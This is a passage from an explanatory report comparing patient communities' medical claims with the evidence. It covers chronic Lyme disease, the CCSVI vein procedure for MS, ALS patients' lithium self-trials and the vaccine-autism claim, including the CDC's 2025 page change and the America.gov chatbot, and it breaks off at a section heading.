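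The new panel heard 18 presenters at a public hearing in July 2009. Its *Final report of the Lyme disease review panel* (2010) concluded that the evidence justified every recommendation and that the guidelines needed no changes.

Blumenthal had good reason to object to undisclosed interests, and the second process was more open than the first. But a conflict of interest justifies having someone else check a conclusion; it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Anyone who read "serious flaws" in the 2008 headlines as support for long-term antibiotics would have been misled. The society convened the second panel itself, so sceptics could still doubt the panel's independence. They have less reason to doubt PLEASE, a publicly funded Dutch trial that reached a similar conclusion six years later.

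The case suggests that politicians can usefully force an expert body to disclose its interests and hear its critics, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a drug works.

### The National Academies and the US government

The National Academies' 2025 committee included people with lasting symptoms after Lyme disease. It found 19 North American studies of treatments. Only five were randomised, blinded trials, and all five tested antibiotics. The committee concluded that clinical research had not identified any safe and effective treatment. It left open whether antibiotics might help if doctors used them differently, but said there was no clear scientific rationale for focusing almost entirely on them. It wanted trials of treatments for fatigue, pain and poor concentration to start now, before researchers agree on a cause.

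Patient advocates welcomed the report. In *National Academies report opens a new chapter in Lyme research*, Diamond called the report a turning point because it said patients' symptoms are real. The report did not endorse the treatment that many patients want.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has moved closer to the community's position under its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. HHS's *Secretary Kennedy Convenes Lyme Disease Patients and Providers* (2025) says that current tests "often miss early or late-stage infection". This claim is right about early infection but misleading about late infection. Some advocates doubted that much would follow. The Sick Times' *HHS hosts event and announces new initiatives for Lyme disease* (2025) noted that a long COVID web page HHS had promised three months earlier had still not appeared.

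In May 2026 HHS announced money for tick control and research prizes, which few people would oppose. It also said its website would link patients to the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society's directory of clinicians. The society's guidelines support longer courses of antibiotics. *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science* (Cara, 2026) quotes the physician Adam Gaffney, who called the plan "yet another love letter to medical pseudoscience".

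Neither announcement recommends months of antibiotics or cites a new trial. But a patient who follows the link from a government website could reasonably assume that the department endorses the treatment the linked site offers. An AI assistant that ranks sources by their web address could make the same mistake. In November 2026, HHS announced in its *Press Room* $3.7 million in prizes for AI tools that address Lyme disease and other "invisible illnesses".

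## Multiple sclerosis: the demand for a procedure to open neck veins

Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord, and can impair sight, balance, hand control and walking. Most people start with the relapsing-remitting form, in which attacks alternate with partial or full recovery. From 2009, many people with MS came to believe that doctors could relieve the disease by widening the veins in their necks. Like patients with chronic Lyme disease, they wanted a treatment that most specialists refused to give. Trials had already found no lasting benefit from long courses of antibiotics for Lyme disease, but nobody had yet compared the vein procedure with a sham procedure.

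### Zamboni's hypothesis

Blood from the brain returns to the heart through veins in the neck and chest. Paolo Zamboni, a vascular surgeon at the University of Ferrara in Italy, proposed that these veins are too narrow in people with MS, so blood drains slowly or flows backwards. He suspected that iron then leaks into the brain and helps drive the disease. He called the condition chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency, or CCSVI.

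The idea had a long history. Stolz (2015), in *Chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency*, notes that a German pathologist described MS lesions around small veins in 1863. In the 1930s and 1940s, Tracy Putnam suspected that clots in these veins caused the inflammation. He gave patients blood thinners, without convincing results.

In *Chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency in patients with multiple sclerosis*, Zamboni, Galeotti and colleagues (2008) used ultrasound to examine 65 people with MS and 235 without it. They looked for five signs of poor drainage and treated two or more as abnormal. All 65 patients had at least two signs, and nobody else did. Even well-established medical tests rarely separate people with a disease from people without it so cleanly, which was a good reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat the work.

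The paper also reported that abnormal drainage raised the risk of MS 43-fold. That figure comes from counting signs instead of people. The patients had 180 signs out of a possible 325, and the comparison group had 33 out of 1,175. The odds ratio is (180 ÷ 145) ÷ (33 ÷ 1,142), or about 43. Each person entered the calculation five times, so the estimate looked more precise than it was.

Zamboni's team then treated the same 65 patients. The doctors passed a catheter up from the groin and inflated a small balloon inside each narrowed vein for 30 to 60 seconds. Zamboni, Galeotti and colleagues reported the results in 2009 in *A prospective open-label study of endovascular treatment of chronic cerebrospinal venous insufficiency*. Among patients with relapsing-remitting MS, the share free of relapses rose from 27% to 50%, and the share with active brain lesions fell from 50% to 12%. About half the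 treated jugular veins narrowed again during follow-up. The study had no comparison group, and the neurologists who assessed the patients knew they had been treated. In the paper, Zamboni's team called for a randomised trial.

### Why the first results were misleading

In relapsing-remitting MS, as in other illnesses that fluctuate, people who try a treatment after a bad spell often improve anyway. Active lesions also come and go, so a later scan can look better without any treatment.

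Zamboni's later trial shows how large this effect can be. It admitted people with relapsing-remitting MS only if they had relapsed in the previous two years. Those given a sham procedure had averaged 1.8 relapses over those two years, or 0.9 a year, and averaged 0.39 in the year after it. Their relapse rate fell by more than half although nobody had widened their veins. Without a comparison group, a surgeon could easily have credited the procedure with that improvement.

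Hope could also have improved patients' scores for disability and quality of life. An AI assistant asked about the procedure in 2010 could not have cited a controlled trial on either side. It could have explained why the reported improvements were weak evidence, which would have been more useful than saying that neurologists disapproved.

### How patients organised and travelled

In November 2009 the Canadian broadcaster CTV aired a documentary about Zamboni's work. CTV News later described a "firestorm" of interest from patients and scientists. Patients in Canada, which has the world's highest rate of MS, called the procedure "liberation therapy". They set up Facebook groups, posted videos of their recoveries and lobbied politicians.

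Canada never approved the procedure for MS, so patients paid for it at clinics in countries including the United States, Poland and Costa Rica. The medical journal CMAJ reported in 2017 that thousands of Canadians were thought to have travelled for it. Anthony Traboulsee, a neurologist at the University of British Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "tension between science and social media", where people posted compelling stories of feeling dramatically better. Even a sincere story could be weak evidence about the procedure, particularly if the patient told it soon after coming home. CMAJ noted that, by patients' own accounts, any improvement was short-lived.

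Some patients suffered serious harm. At Stanford University, where a radiologist had begun treating people with MS, one patient died of a brain haemorrhage while taking blood thinners after the procedure. In another patient, a stent, a metal tube meant to hold the vein open, slipped into the heart, and surgeons had to remove it. Mahir Mostic, a 35-year-old from Ontario, had a stent put in at a clinic in Costa Rica in 2010. A clot formed around it, and he died that October after returning to Costa Rica for treatment. In May 2012 the FDA warned of deaths, strokes, blood clots, nerve damage and stents that had moved.

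How often such harm occurred is unclear, because clinics in many countries treated patients without recording the results in a shared register, and some patients who travelled for treatment had trouble getting follow-up care at home. Several of the worst injuries involved stents, whereas Zamboni's studies used only balloons and reported no serious complications. An assistant that cited only those studies on safety would therefore have misinformed someone whose clinic planned to use a stent.

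### Pressure for public trials

In August 2010 an expert panel advised Canada's government not to pay for a trial yet, because studies of whether people with MS really had narrower veins were still under way. Campaigners kept pressing for a trial, and in June 2011 the government agreed to fund one. It cost Can$5.4 million, according to Endovascular Today's *Double-Blind Study Compares Angioplasty to Sham to Treat CCSVI in MS* (2017). The national health research agency, the MS Society of Canada and three provinces shared the cost.

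Italy's Emilia-Romagna region paid for a second trial. Zamboni, Tesio and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy and Safety of Extracranial Vein Angioplasty in Multiple Sclerosis*, say the region was responding to public pressure and to calls for trials from NICE and the Italian health ministry. They acknowledge that some neurologists considered a trial unethical and a waste of money, given how little evidence there was for the theory.

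The patients' demand for a trial was more reasonable than their confidence that the procedure worked. The critics were right that the theory alone did not justify the expense of a trial, but thousands of people were already paying for the procedure and running its risks, and only a controlled trial could show whether it worked.

### Narrow veins in healthy people

Other laboratories could not reproduce Zamboni's complete separation between people with MS and people without it. Patti, Nicoletti and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Sclerosis and CCSVI*, examined 148 people with MS in Sicily and found CCSVI in 18.9% of them, compared with 100% in Ferrara. Some early studies still found it more often in people with MS than in others. The results varied so much partly because ultrasound of neck veins depends on the operator's skill and the veins change size with posture and breathing.

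The larger studies did not support a link between CCSVI and MS. An Italian study called CoSMo examined more than 1,700 people, and specialists who did not know the diagnoses reviewed the scans. They found CCSVI in about 3% of people with MS, 3% of people with other neurological diseases and 2% of healthy people. MS Australia notes that studies funded by the American and Canadian MS societies also suggested that drainage problems were no more common in people with MS.

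In 2013, Traboulsee and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a study using venography, in which doctors inject dye into the veins and take X-rays. They found at least one major vein narrowed by more than half in 74% of people with MS, 66% of their siblings and 70% of unrelated healthy people. So patients who saw narrow veins on their own scans were often right that the veins were narrow, but they had no scans of healthy people for comparison, which would probably have looked much the same.

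### The trials in Canada and Italy

Traboulsee led the Canadian trial. His team used venography to find people with MS whose veins had narrowed by more than half, and randomly assigned 104 of them to balloon treatment or a sham procedure. Neither the patients nor the research staff knew who had received which. The limbic, a medical news site, reported that quality of life improved briefly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. After 48 weeks, the average score for physical quality of life had risen by little more than one point out of 100 in each group. CMAJ reported no difference in new brain lesions either.

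Zamboni led the Italian trial, Brave Dreams. It randomly assigned 115 people with relapsing-remitting MS, two-thirds to the balloon and one-third to a sham. To make the sham convincing, the doctor moved the catheter suddenly through the jugular vein and made a remark suggesting the vein had been widened. The main test of function combined walking, balance, hand control, bladder emptying and eyesight.

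| Outcome after a year | Balloon | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Function improved | 41% | 49% |
| Had at least one relapse | 23% | 31% |
| New brain lesions, average | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| No new brain lesions | 63% | 49% |
| Blood flow restored, by ultrasound | 54% | 38% |

Chance could easily explain the differences in function, relapses and lesions. The confidence interval for function ruled out a benefit of more than about 10 percentage points, less than the 15 the investigators had been looking for. Zamboni and colleagues concluded that doctors could not recommend the procedure for people with MS.

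The trial's evidence on brain lesions was much weaker. The investigators had planned to recruit 423 people with relapsing-remitting MS. They calculated afterwards that with 115, they had only a 17% chance of detecting the reduction in lesions they had hoped for. They blamed the shortfall partly on neurologists who would not refer patients to a trial of a controversial idea, and partly on patients who were reluctant to risk getting a sham procedure or had already gone to a private clinic.

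Zamboni told CMAJ that he accepted the result but thought the trial was too small to be conclusive. His team also pointed to a possible delayed benefit, because fewer people in the balloon group had new lesions in the second half of the year. They had looked for this pattern after seeing the data, and it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. The Canadian trial's finding on lesions makes a real effect even less likely.

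The balloon restored normal flow in only about half the patients, so a believer in the theory could also fairly object that the trial did not properly test whether better drainage helps. But that objection does not justify the procedure, because patients were paying for the balloon, which did not improve their lives.

Some advocates had suspected the Canadian team of wanting to disprove the theory, so Traboulsee welcomed the involvement of Zamboni, whom they could hardly suspect of that. By then, interest among Canadian patients had been falling for a couple of years. Traboulsee attributed this to the imaging studies and to word from people whose improvements had not lasted.

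### ALS patients who tested lithium

Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) also became hopeful about a treatment from a small Italian study, and they tested it themselves. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and most people die within three to five years of diagnosis. In February 2008 the study reported that lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, slowed the disease in 16 patients who took it with the standard ALS drug, compared with 28 who took the standard drug alone. Scientific American's *Control Group* points out that the study was unblinded and that the patients on lithium seemed to have a slower form of ALS before they started.

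Patients immediately asked their doctors for lithium. Humberto Macedo, a patient in Brazil, and Karen Felzer, an American whose relative had ALS, organised them to record their doses, side effects and progress online. Many did so on PatientsLikeMe, a company's website where members share health data. Wicks (2018) says in *Patient, study thyself* that more than 160 people had joined within six months. Paul Wicks worked for PatientsLikeMe, so he is not a neutral judge of the project.

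The organisers' own analysis found no benefit. In *Results of Patients Like Me trial for lithium*, Felzer and Macedo reported that 191 people had started the drug and 71 had stopped because of side effects or faster decline. Those who stayed on it declined at the same rate as 63 patients who had not taken it. About half had side effects, and 12% had severe ones.

PatientsLikeMe's researchers then made a more careful comparison, which they published in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2011. ALS progresses much faster in some people than in others, so comparing lithium users with everyone else could mislead, as it may have done in the Italian study. The researchers therefore matched patients by how their illness had progressed *before* treatment. Okun (2018), in *Virtual Trials*, describes the method:

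1. Members rated functions such as speaking, swallowing, walking and breathing on a standard ALS scale, which runs from 48 (normal) down to 0.
2. For each person on lithium, an algorithm took the scores from before the first dose.
3. It searched the website's other ALS members for people who had not taken lithium and whose scores had followed a similar course.
4. The researchers compared how the two groups' scores changed over the next 12 months.

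Suppose a woman's score fell from 42 to 36 in the six months before she took lithium, and the algorithm found three people whose scores had fallen in the same way. If they lost another six points in the next six months and she lost three, lithium may have halved her rate of decline. If she also lost six, it probably did nothing. One such comparison proves little, because ALS can speed up or slow down, but these variations tend to average out over many patients.

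The researchers compared 149 people who had taken lithium for at least two months with 447 matched controls and found no difference in progression.

Unlike random assignment, matching balances only what the researchers measured, and people who persuaded a doctor to prescribe lithium may have differed from the others in ways the scores did not capture. Swan (2012), in *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies*, reports that 348 members had started the drug, so more than half did not qualify for the comparison, and only 78 took it for a full year. Janssens and Kraft (2012), in *Research Conducted Using Data Obtained through Online Communities*, question whether a study with such limitations can show that a treatment has no effect.

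Felzer and Macedo had a good answer to this objection. The patients knew they were taking lithium and hoped it would work, and those who got sicker were less likely to keep reporting. Both biases should have made the drug look better than it was, yet it showed no benefit. The same biases would have made a positive result much less convincing. Randomised trials settled the matter, and Wicks counts at least five that confirmed the finding. A later analysis, described in *Role of the UNC13 family in human diseases*, suggests that lithium may help a small group of patients with a particular genetic variant. Researchers found that group by reanalysing finished trials, so the result justifies a new trial but not prescribing the drug.

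The ALS patients had some advantages over people with MS. ALS usually gets steadily worse, so a drug's failure to slow it becomes clear within months, whereas MS can improve by itself for a year. It was also easier for the ALS patients to stop taking a cheap pill than for someone who had paid for an operation abroad to admit that it had failed. But the ALS patients had also agreed to collect data that could prove them wrong, and they published the data when it did.

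Some ALS patients later used the same methods to undermine proper trials. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* (Wicks, 2014) describes trial participants who pooled reports of their side effects online to work out who was taking the real drug, much as AIDS patients had opened their capsules to taste the powder.

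## Vaccines and autism: a rejected claim that reached a government website and its chatbot

Interest in the vein procedure for MS faded within a few years of the first controlled studies. The claim that childhood vaccines cause autism has lasted much longer, although researchers have tested it in millions of children and found no link. In November 2025 the CDC, the main US public health agency, rewrote a page of its website to suggest the claim might be true. Ten months later the US government launched a chatbot that answers only from official sources.

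### The Wakefield paper

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, nine of them autistic. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor had linked the first symptoms to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The study had no comparison group, and Wakefield's team wrote that they had not proved an association. At a press conference, Wakefield nevertheless suggested giving children the three vaccines separately.

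The journalist Brian Deer later found that some of the families had come to the hospital through campaigners against MMR. If children enter a study partly because their parents blame a vaccine, the number of parents who blame it is not evidence of what the vaccine does. Lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had also paid Wakefield more than £400,000.

Ten members of the team withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004. *The Lancet* retracted the whole paper in February 2010, after Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The council struck him off the medical register that May. In *The BMJ* in 2011, Deer compared the paper with the children's records. Some of the children had shown signs of developmental problems before they were vaccinated, and some whom the paper described as having regressed into autism were not autistic. Wakefield denies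 fraud.

### Why the link persuaded parents

Many parents had noticed signs of autism after their child's MMR shot before they had heard of Wakefield. Doctors in the United States give the first MMR dose at 12 to 15 months. Parents often notice autism in a child's second year, and some children lose words they had already learned. Helen Tager-Flusberg, an autism researcher at Boston University, says in KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism* that these parents believe "they had the perfect child who suddenly has been taken from them" and look for an external reason. MMR can also cause a fever, and occasionally a seizure, a week or two after the injection, so a parent who remembers a bad reaction may be remembering correctly.

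Coincidence alone would lead many parents to notice the first signs of autism soon after an MMR injection. If one child in 50 is autistic and 90% of children receive MMR, then out of a million children, 18,000 would be both autistic and vaccinated. If their parents first notice signs in the 12 months after the injection, with each month equally likely, about 1,500 of those parents would notice them within the first month.

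The signs often start earlier than parents realise. In 1994 Osterling and Dawson compared home videos of first birthday parties and found that children who later received an autism diagnosis already pointed less and looked less at other people. Some evidence suggests that autism begins before birth. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a study of children's brain tissue that found unusual arrangements of cells in layers that form during pregnancy, though the study does not explain every case.

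### What the large studies found

Tager-Flusberg recalls that when the claims about vaccines emerged, scientists "didn't dismiss them out of hand." According to a summary that the CDC once published, an early study by Taylor and colleagues (1999) looked at timing in 498 autistic children in Britain. The children were diagnosed at the same age whether they had the MMR vaccine before 18 months, later or never, and regressions did not cluster after vaccination.

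The strongest single study of MMR came from Denmark, where national registers record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses. Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010 from their first birthday until August 2013, counting each child as unvaccinated until the day of the injection. During that time, 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The study compared the rate of new diagnoses in vaccinated and unvaccinated children of the same age, adjusting for sex, year of birth, other vaccines and known risk factors for autism. If the vaccine caused autism, the rate would be higher in vaccinated children. Their rate was 0.93 times that of unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02.

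The study did not assign children to vaccination at random, and the most serious worry is that parents who already have an autistic child may refuse MMR for the next one. Because autism runs in families, these refusals would raise the autism rate among unvaccinated children and could hide a harm from the vaccine. Hviid's team therefore looked separately at children with an autistic sibling and again found no increase in autism after MMR.

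When studies failed to support one version of the claim, campaigners moved to another, and researchers tested that too.

| Suspected cause | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | 657,461 Danish children, with and without the vaccine | No increase in autism |
| Thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury | US diagnoses before and after manufacturers removed it from nearly all childhood vaccines by 2001 | Diagnoses kept rising |
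| Too many vaccines too early | 256 autistic American children and 752 others, by the number of proteins and sugars in their vaccines | No difference in exposure |
| Aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response | More than 1.2 million Danish children, by the amount of aluminium in their vaccines | No increase in autism |

The American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, according to Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*.

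### What a study can rule out

A study can show that any effect of a vaccine on autism must be smaller than a certain size, but it cannot show that the vaccine has never caused a case. In the Danish study, the top of the confidence interval was 1.02, a 2% increase in risk. About 1% of the children were diagnosed with autism, so if the adjustments worked, the study is incompatible with MMR causing more than roughly one extra case per 5,000 children. It could not detect a harm to one child in 100,000.

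Campaigners claim a much larger effect. They blame vaccines for much of the rise in diagnoses, from about one American child in 150 in 2000 to one in 31 in 2022. If MMR caused a fifth of the autism among vaccinated children, their autism rate would be 1.25 times that of unvaccinated children, far outside the Danish interval. The studies therefore refute the claim that parents hear from campaigners.

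The evidence is less direct for some other vaccines. FactCheck.org concedes in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) that researchers have not tested every infant vaccine individually. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, called the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject" a link with autism. Voices for Vaccines, a group that promotes vaccination, points out that such wording often reflects a lack of data rather than warning signs. The institute's report favoured rejecting a link with MMR. Studies of thimerosal and aluminium provide indirect evidence about the other vaccines, many of which contained one or both. An assistant could reasonably tell a parent that the evidence against a link is strongest for MMR, and that researchers have found no good evidence of a link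 for any of the others.

A randomised trial could test the remaining vaccines more directly, but investigators would have to leave children unprotected against dangerous infections. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told FactCheck.org that for the same reason nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes.

### The cost in measles

One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks only when each case leads to fewer than one new case, so between 92% (1 − 1/12) and 94% (1 − 1/18) of people need to be immune. Two doses of MMR protect about 97% of recipients, so at least 95% of people need to be vaccinated. Small falls in vaccination can therefore cause large outbreaks, particularly if unvaccinated families live near one another.

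In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received MMR fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Wakefield's claim and newspaper coverage of it probably caused much of this fall, since the decline started soon after his paper appeared and affected MMR more than other vaccines. Measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

In the United States, MMR coverage among children starting school fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. In 2025 the country had more than 2,000 confirmed measles cases, the most in over three decades, and three unvaccinated people died. It is hard to say how much of the decline in coverage is due to fears about autism, because the pandemic disrupted routine appointments and disputes over COVID-19 vaccines made some parents suspicious of all vaccines.

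The risk from measles is also a reason to vaccinate for a parent who worries about the tiny effect that no study can exclude. That effect is hypothetical, while measles is known to kill between one and three of every 1,000 children who catch it.

### A divided community

Parents organised around the claim in several countries. In Britain, a parents' group called JABS campaigned for families who believed that vaccines had injured their children. In the United States, about 5,000 families sought money from a federal compensation court, claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The court heard test cases and rejected all of them in 2009 and 2010. Kennedy led Children's Health Defense, an advocacy group that promotes the claim, before he entered politics.

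In *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC now cites as a reason for more research the belief of about half of surveyed parents of autistic children that vaccines played a part. That figure may be accurate. The parents' belief is a reason to investigate, as researchers did, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence from studies that counted autism cases.

Other parts of the community rejected the claim. Alison Singer, who has an autistic daughter, left a senior post at the charity Autism Speaks in 2009 because it kept spending money on vaccine research, and co-founded the Autism Science Foundation. KFF Health News reported that after the CDC changed its page in 2025, the foundation, the Autism Society of America and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network condemned the change. The network, which is run by autistic people, called the CDC's new claims "lies."

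Parents and autistic people can have different interests. Campaigns that describe autism as an injury offer some parents an explanation and perhaps compensation, but they also tell autistic people that something damaged them. Sean O'Leary, a pediatrician who chairs the American Academy of Pediatrics' infectious diseases committee, feared that the new page would "further stigmatize" autistic people. An assistant that wrote "the autism community believes vaccines are to blame" would be relying on some parents' account of what autistic people think.

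### How the CDC changed its page

Until November 2025, the CDC's website stated that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients" and autism, as a saved copy of its *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) shows. The CDC changed the page on 19 November, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025). In the new version, the CDC said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link.

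No new study prompted the change. According to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, political appointees at HHS devised it without consulting the CDC's specialists. Kennedy then said that he had ordered it himself. He acknowledged that studies had found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine or thimerosal, but argued that gaps remained in vaccine safety science (Swenson, 2025, *Kennedy admits that he personally ordered CDC to update website*).

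The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair was Bill Cassidy, a Republican and physician whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. The heading and the text below it had opposite meanings, so readers could quote the same official page in support of either view.

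Some of the page's details are accurate. The CDC acknowledges there that reviews found no association between MMR and autism "with a high strength of evidence", and it quotes the Institute of Medicine's 2012 wording correctly. The argument built on these details is much weaker:

- The accusation that authorities ignored supporting studies conflicts with the page's own account of a study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism. Government reviewers examined that study in 2014 and judged the evidence insufficient.
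- The CDC points to a correlation between the growing number of infant vaccines and the rise in autism. Many things increased over those decades, and diagnoses also rose because doctors broadened the definition and looked harder. Japan stopped using MMR in 1993, and in Yokohama diagnoses kept rising afterwards.
- From the Danish aluminium study, the CDC picks out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome, one autism-related diagnosis, in children born between 2007 and 2018. The study's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 27 positive results among 540 independent comparisons.

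HHS called the new text "a common-sense update". When KFF Health News asked for a specific study showing a link, the department's spokesperson did not respond.

### How medical bodies answered

Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that anyone repeating the myth was "misinformed or intentionally trying to mislead parents". O'Leary told reporters that "we can no longer trust health-related information coming from our government". Cassidy, who had voted to confirm Kennedy, wrote that childhood vaccines are safe and "will not cause autism".

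Autism researchers disagreed about how much to distrust the CDC. Eric Fombonne of Oregon Health & Science University told The Transmitter that he would no longer accept any CDC finding unless the agency had specified its analysis in advance and released all the data. Maureen Durkin of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Durkin's view fits the evidence better for pages that specialists wrote and nobody has since altered. But readers cannot easily identify those pages, so Fombonne's caution makes sense for any new claim about vaccines.

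The CDC's page did not change researchers' views on vaccines and autism, just as Mbeki's policy had not changed researchers' views on HIV. A 2025 World Health Organization review also found no link. But American parents now had official guidance that differed from the scientific consensus.

### What the page says now

The CDC revised the page again in July 2026, while Cassidy was deciding whether to support Erica Schwartz, the administration's nominee to lead the agency. He said he would support her, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported that the updated page still called "vaccines do not cause autism" a claim that was not evidence-based.

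*Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Kennedy's promised HHS investigation had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism. By then, President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. He has also proposed splitting each vaccine into five smaller doses. *Media Monitor* notes that manufacturers already run studies to find the lowest dose that works, so a smaller dose might leave a child without immunity.

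### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot meant to spare people from searching thousands of government websites. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its developers built it with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The White House promised "simple answers only from official government sources".

That rule works well for questions the government decides, such as how to renew a passport, but badly for scientific questions such as what causes autism. On health, the chatbot cites agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. A chatbot that followed the rule strictly and relied on the CDC's page would tell parents that the question is open. It could give a better answer if it found a different official page, or if it broke the rule and drew on what the underlying model had learned from the medical literature.

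The next day, Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reports that it answered some correctly and others incorrectly. A parent who received one correct answer would therefore have had little reason to trust the next, although every answer came with the same promise of official sources.

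The chatbot's answers on politics also changed soon after the launch. At first it contradicted Trump's false claim that he had won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some of these questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), which led to speculation that the administration had intervened. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers while others got refusals. Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so mixed results alone would not prove interference. But no new evidence about the 2020 election emerged that week, so the change was not a response to new facts. The operator of an official chatbot could change its health answers in the same way, without editing any web pages.

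### Kennedy's case for AI

On the day of the launch, Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI could "free us from medical tyranny". He said it could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", and that officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. His argument will appeal to many patients whom doctors have dismissed or misdiagnosed. He also made a fair practical point, quoted in Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026), that a doctor with six minutes cannot read a thousand-page medical record but AI can.

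On vaccines and autism, though, an assistant that checked the evidence would contradict Kennedy. Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made this objection in Perrone (2026), *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. He said AI aggregates the medical literature, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". An HHS spokesperson replied that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology, and that Kennedy wanted people to use AI to question their own health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

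Emanuel is probably right about what a model learns in training, since the CDC's new page is one document set against decades of studies that found no link. But many assistants search the web before they answer, and a search for "CDC vaccines autism" leads to the changed page. An assistant's answer may then depend on whether it treats the CDC as the final authority or checks the page against the studies it cites.

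Audits from before the change cannot show which of these happens. In February 2025, when the CDC's page still matched the science, researchers asked five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, ten questions each about vaccines. This was part of a larger test described in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Vaccines were one of the chatbots' best subjects, but the researchers still rated 22% of those answers (11 of 50) problematic, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Testing the page's influence would require asking each assistant the same questions with web search on and off and comparing the answers.

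## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Large studies refuted the claim that vaccines cause autism, while complaints about mesh and antidepressants led regulators to change their advice. Someone who hears a new complaint from patients has to respond before studies or regulators have settled it, so it would help to know which features the correct claims shared.

The table lists 13 claims from the six cases. Some members of the relevant community made each claim, and others often disagreed. "Benefit" means a claim that a treatment works. Hardly anyone had rated the evidence with GRADE at the time, so the third column describes the evidence instead of giving a GRADE rating.

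| What patients said | Kind of claim | Consensus at the time, and the evidence for it | Later verdict | Cost of following the losing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials shut out too many patients | Trial design | Strict entry rules; experts already disagreed about them | Largely right | Slow trials and late access to drugs |
| Inhaled pentamidine prevents pneumonia | Benefit | Unproven; no trials yet | Right | Preventable pneumonia |
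| AZT helps before symptoms appear | Benefit | US agencies agreed, after a trial of about a year; Europeans doubted it | No lasting benefit | Side effects |
| HIV is harmless | Cause | HIV causes AIDS; several strong kinds of evidence | Wrong | More than 330,000 deaths in South Africa |
| Graded exercise makes ME/CFS worse | Harm | Exercise helps; unblinded trials | Guidelines now warn of it; frequency unknown | Relapses that nobody counted |
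| XMRV causes ME/CFS | Cause | None yet; one striking paper | Wrong | Side effects of needless HIV drugs |
| COVID-19 symptoms can last for months | Existence | Mild cases clear up in about two weeks; little follow-up | Right | Late recognition |
| Antidepressant withdrawal can be long and severe | Harm | Usually mild, about a week; short trials | Right; frequency after long use unknown | Withdrawal mistaken for relapse |
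| Vaginal mesh causes severe pain | Harm | Complications are rare; few trials before sale | Right; full frequency unknown | Chronic pain and further surgery |
| Months of antibiotics relieve chronic Lyme disease | Benefit | No lasting benefit; several randomised trials | Probably wrong for most patients | Fatal infections |
| Widening neck veins relieves MS | Benefit | Most neurologists doubted it; no controlled trial yet | Wrong | Deaths, strokes and large bills |
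| Lithium slows ALS | Benefit | None yet; one small unblinded study | Wrong for most patients | Side effects |
| Vaccines cause autism | Harm and cause | No link; studies of millions of children | Wrong | Measles outbreaks and deaths |

The largest known loss came from rejecting a well-supported consensus. But the evidence in the last column is uneven, because researchers could estimate deaths in South Africa from national statistics, while nobody kept a register of women with mesh or of patients whom exercise had made worse.

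### Harms, causes and benefits

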